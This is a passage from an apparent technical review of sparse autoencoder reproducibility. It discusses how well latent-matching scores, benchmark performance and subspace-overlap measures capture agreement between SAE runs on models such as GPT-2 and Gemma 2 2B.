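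A small layer error almost always meant a small output error. Predicting that a pair passes when its layer error is at most 0.25 was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. Li added this rule after scoring the main comparisons, but it reuses the original tolerance and has no fitted threshold. Another rule, fixed in advance, uses only weights and was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs. It requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, thresholds that Li fitted on a separate DINOv2 setting. Predicting that every pair fails would be wrong for 12% of pairs in the setting with the fewest passes.

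Li's shuffled copies show that decoder cosine alone can be badly misleading. Each copy keeps the SAE's decoder vectors but reassigns its encoder vectors and biases among the latents, so every matched pair has a decoder cosine of 1, yet none passes. No pairs passed in the random-decoder controls either, but that result is less informative because such pairs could hardly pass. With 6,144 latents in 768 dimensions, the best random partner has a cosine of about 0.13, so the layer error is at least 0.98.

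A substitution test replaces a latent's contribution with that of its match and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Cao and colleagues check their matches between layers this way. The swap changes the activations by the difference between the two contributions, which the layer error also measures, so substitution and ablation should agree as long as the later layers respond roughly linearly. The test needs to compare the change in output with the effect of removing the latent, because otherwise a latent that hardly affects the output would pass with any equally weak partner.

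*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that activation and functional agreement lagged behind decoder agreement. This matters because, in Li's formula, a rise in $c$ reduces the error only as far as $\rho$ allows. The null-calibration study recommends that benchmarks report reconstruction together with decoder agreement relative to chance, activation agreement on held-out data, and a test against known directions or downstream behaviour.

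### SAEs that perform alike with few shared latents

Functional tests of whole SAEs can give a very different impression from tests of individual latent pairs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trains four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compares them with SAEs trained on 500 million. It scores each SAE on the SAEBench benchmark and matches its latents to those of the 500-million-token SAE using Paulo and Belrose's two-sided rule.

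The benchmark scores changed little. For a ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. The automatic interpretability score was 0.703 against 0.712. On sparse probing the gap was larger, at 0.756 against 0.805. But the overlap between the dictionaries was low and depended strongly on the amount of data:

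| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | Tokens | Same partner in encoder and decoder matching | Shared under the two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The paper concludes that similar function doesn't imply that two SAEs have learned the same features. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well with different latents, which is a good reason not to use benchmark scores to measure overlap. This is consistent with the finding that function lags behind decoder agreement, which concerns whether matched latents behave alike, while SAEBench mostly scores what a whole dictionary can do.

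The shares in the table don't estimate overlap between seeds, because the SAEs differ in the amount of training data and possibly in training length. The paper reports that the number of optimisation steps was fixed and that each activation was used only once, which can't both be true if the batch size is the same. Working out how much of the gap comes from data would require the overlap between two SAEs trained with different seeds, each on 500 million tokens.

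The SAEs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would almost never happen with independent initial weights. A shared start can make both matchings choose the same partner even when the vectors have moved far apart. One of the same-index pairs is the one with an average cosine below 0.2. The partner agreement column therefore probably overstates the agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds.

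*PhysSAE* reports that the degree to which causal effects are concentrated in a few latents was stable across seeds of the underlying network, although the latents themselves weren't stable across seeds of the SAE. This doesn't show that the poorly matched latents are functionally equivalent, because two dictionaries could have equally concentrated effects without sharing any latents.

Similar performance across runs is easier to explain if the stable latents, those that recur, contribute most to it. To test this, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* removes $N$ random stable latents or $4N$ random unstable ones from a GPT-2 SAE. It then measures how well the SAE still reconstructs the activations, and how much GPT-2's next-word predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces them. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage on both measures. Unstable latents fire less often,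 but this can't explain the difference, because the $4N$ unstable latents together fired about 1.6 times as often as the $N$ stable ones. However, the stable latents' larger contribution can't fully explain why a BatchTopK SAE that shares only 2.2% of its latents with its reference still reconstructs nearly as well.

### Latents that span the same plane

Any score for pairs of latents can miss agreement between groups of them. Suppose run A has three latents whose decoder vectors lie in one plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B has three in the same plane at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either run can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents, because every direction lies between two of its neighbouring decoder vectors. But each latent in run A is 60° from its nearest neighbour in run B, a cosine similarity of 0.5. The mean similarity is therefore 0.5 and the shared fraction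 at a threshold of 0.7 is zero, although the two dictionaries cover the same plane. Optimal transport, which lets a latent match several others, would also give 0.5.

A split feature causes a milder version of the same problem. The merged latent for red and round things has a cosine of only 0.71 with each separate latent, but lies entirely in the plane they span. One-to-one matching produces one mediocre pair and leaves one latent without a good partner. PW-MCC has the same limitation, and Song and colleagues leave agreement between subspaces to future work.

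*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests the idea on synthetic data in 32 dimensions. The data have 100 true directions, 80 unrestricted and 20 confined to one plane, and each data point is the sum of eight of them. TopK SAEs trained from several seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly, with a reappearance probability close to 1. The latents matched to the 20 directions in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Even so, the subspace these latents spanned was much more similar between runs than chance would predict, and it had a lower effective rank than the subspace spanned by the other latents.

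The paper attributes the low probability to runs choosing different directions within a shared subspace, but that may not be the full explanation. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46° on either side, so two random directions in the plane match 25% of the time. If the other run has five random directions in the plane, the chance of at least one match is 77%, and with 20 it is 99.7%. A reappearance probability of 0.25 therefore suggests that each run places very few latents in the plane, or that its latents point partly out of it. The similarity between subspaces was above chance, but the experiment doesn't show that the runs recovered the plane exactly.

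The true directions left a trace in what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Take a data point with one direction $g$ from the plane and suppose that the SAE reconstructs everything else correctly, but uses an unstable latent with decoder vector $\hat g$ in place of $g$. Then

$$x - \hat{x} + \hat g \approx g .$$

In the paper, clustering these corrected vectors gave centres that were substantially closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. The method works only on artificial data because it requires knowing how many directions lie in the plane. But the result shows that some information about a feature can remain even when its latent doesn't recur.

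### Measuring subspace overlap in GPT-2

For real SAEs, the paper compares the subspaces occupied by stable and unstable latents. It puts the decoder vectors of one group into a matrix $X$ and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

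If the vectors extend equally along $q$ directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $q$. Uneven singular values lower it. For the main GPT-2 setting, which has 768 dimensions, the paper compares groups of equal size:

| Reappearance probability | Effective rank divided by 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | 0.587 | about 450 |
| 0.05 or less | 0.649 | about 500 |
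| 0.95 or more | 0.808 | about 620 |
| 0.99 or more | 0.804 | about 620 |

Unstable latents are therefore more concentrated than stable ones, but not in anything like a plane. Their region still has hundreds of dimensions.

To test whether other runs have the same region, the paper takes the $r$ strongest directions of the unstable latents in run $a$ and measures how much of the unstable latents in run $s$ lies in their span:

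$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}(r)\, X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2} .$$

$P^{(a)}(r)$ projects a vector onto the span of run $a$'s top $r$ directions, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Decoder vectors have length one, so the measure is the average share of each vector's squared length that lies in the other run's subspace. In the example with angles of 60°, the measure is 1 at $r = 2$, even though no pair of latents matches.

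The score is always 1 at $r = 768$, because the subspace is then the whole space. A random subspace would capture $r/768$ of the vectors on average, or half at $r = 384$. For a given $r$, the highest possible score is the one that run $s$ gets with its own top $r$ directions. Averaged over all pairs of the 96 runs, the scores between runs were close to this limit for both stable and unstable latents. One run's subspace thus captures another run's unstable latents almost as well as the other run's own subspace does.

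The measure can't show that individual latents correspond, because rotating all the vectors within the subspace leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on when the latents are active, so two groups could span the same subspace but respond to different text. It doesn't explain why the subspaces agree, either. All the runs reconstruct the same activations, which vary more along some directions than others, and this alone could cause their unstable latents to lie in the same region.

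One could check this by measuring how much of the unstable latents is captured by the strongest directions in the activations. If these directions captured as much as the other run's unstable latents do, the overlap would be weak evidence about the SAEs. Another test in the paper suggests that the region is at least specific to unstable latents. A linear classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, levelled off at about 0.7. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score only 0.18.

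The paper doesn't claim that different choices of direction in a shared subspace explain every unstable latent. Even where they do, a high subspace score is little help to someone who wants to reuse an explanation or remove a particular latent, because it doesn't identify which latent to use in the other run.
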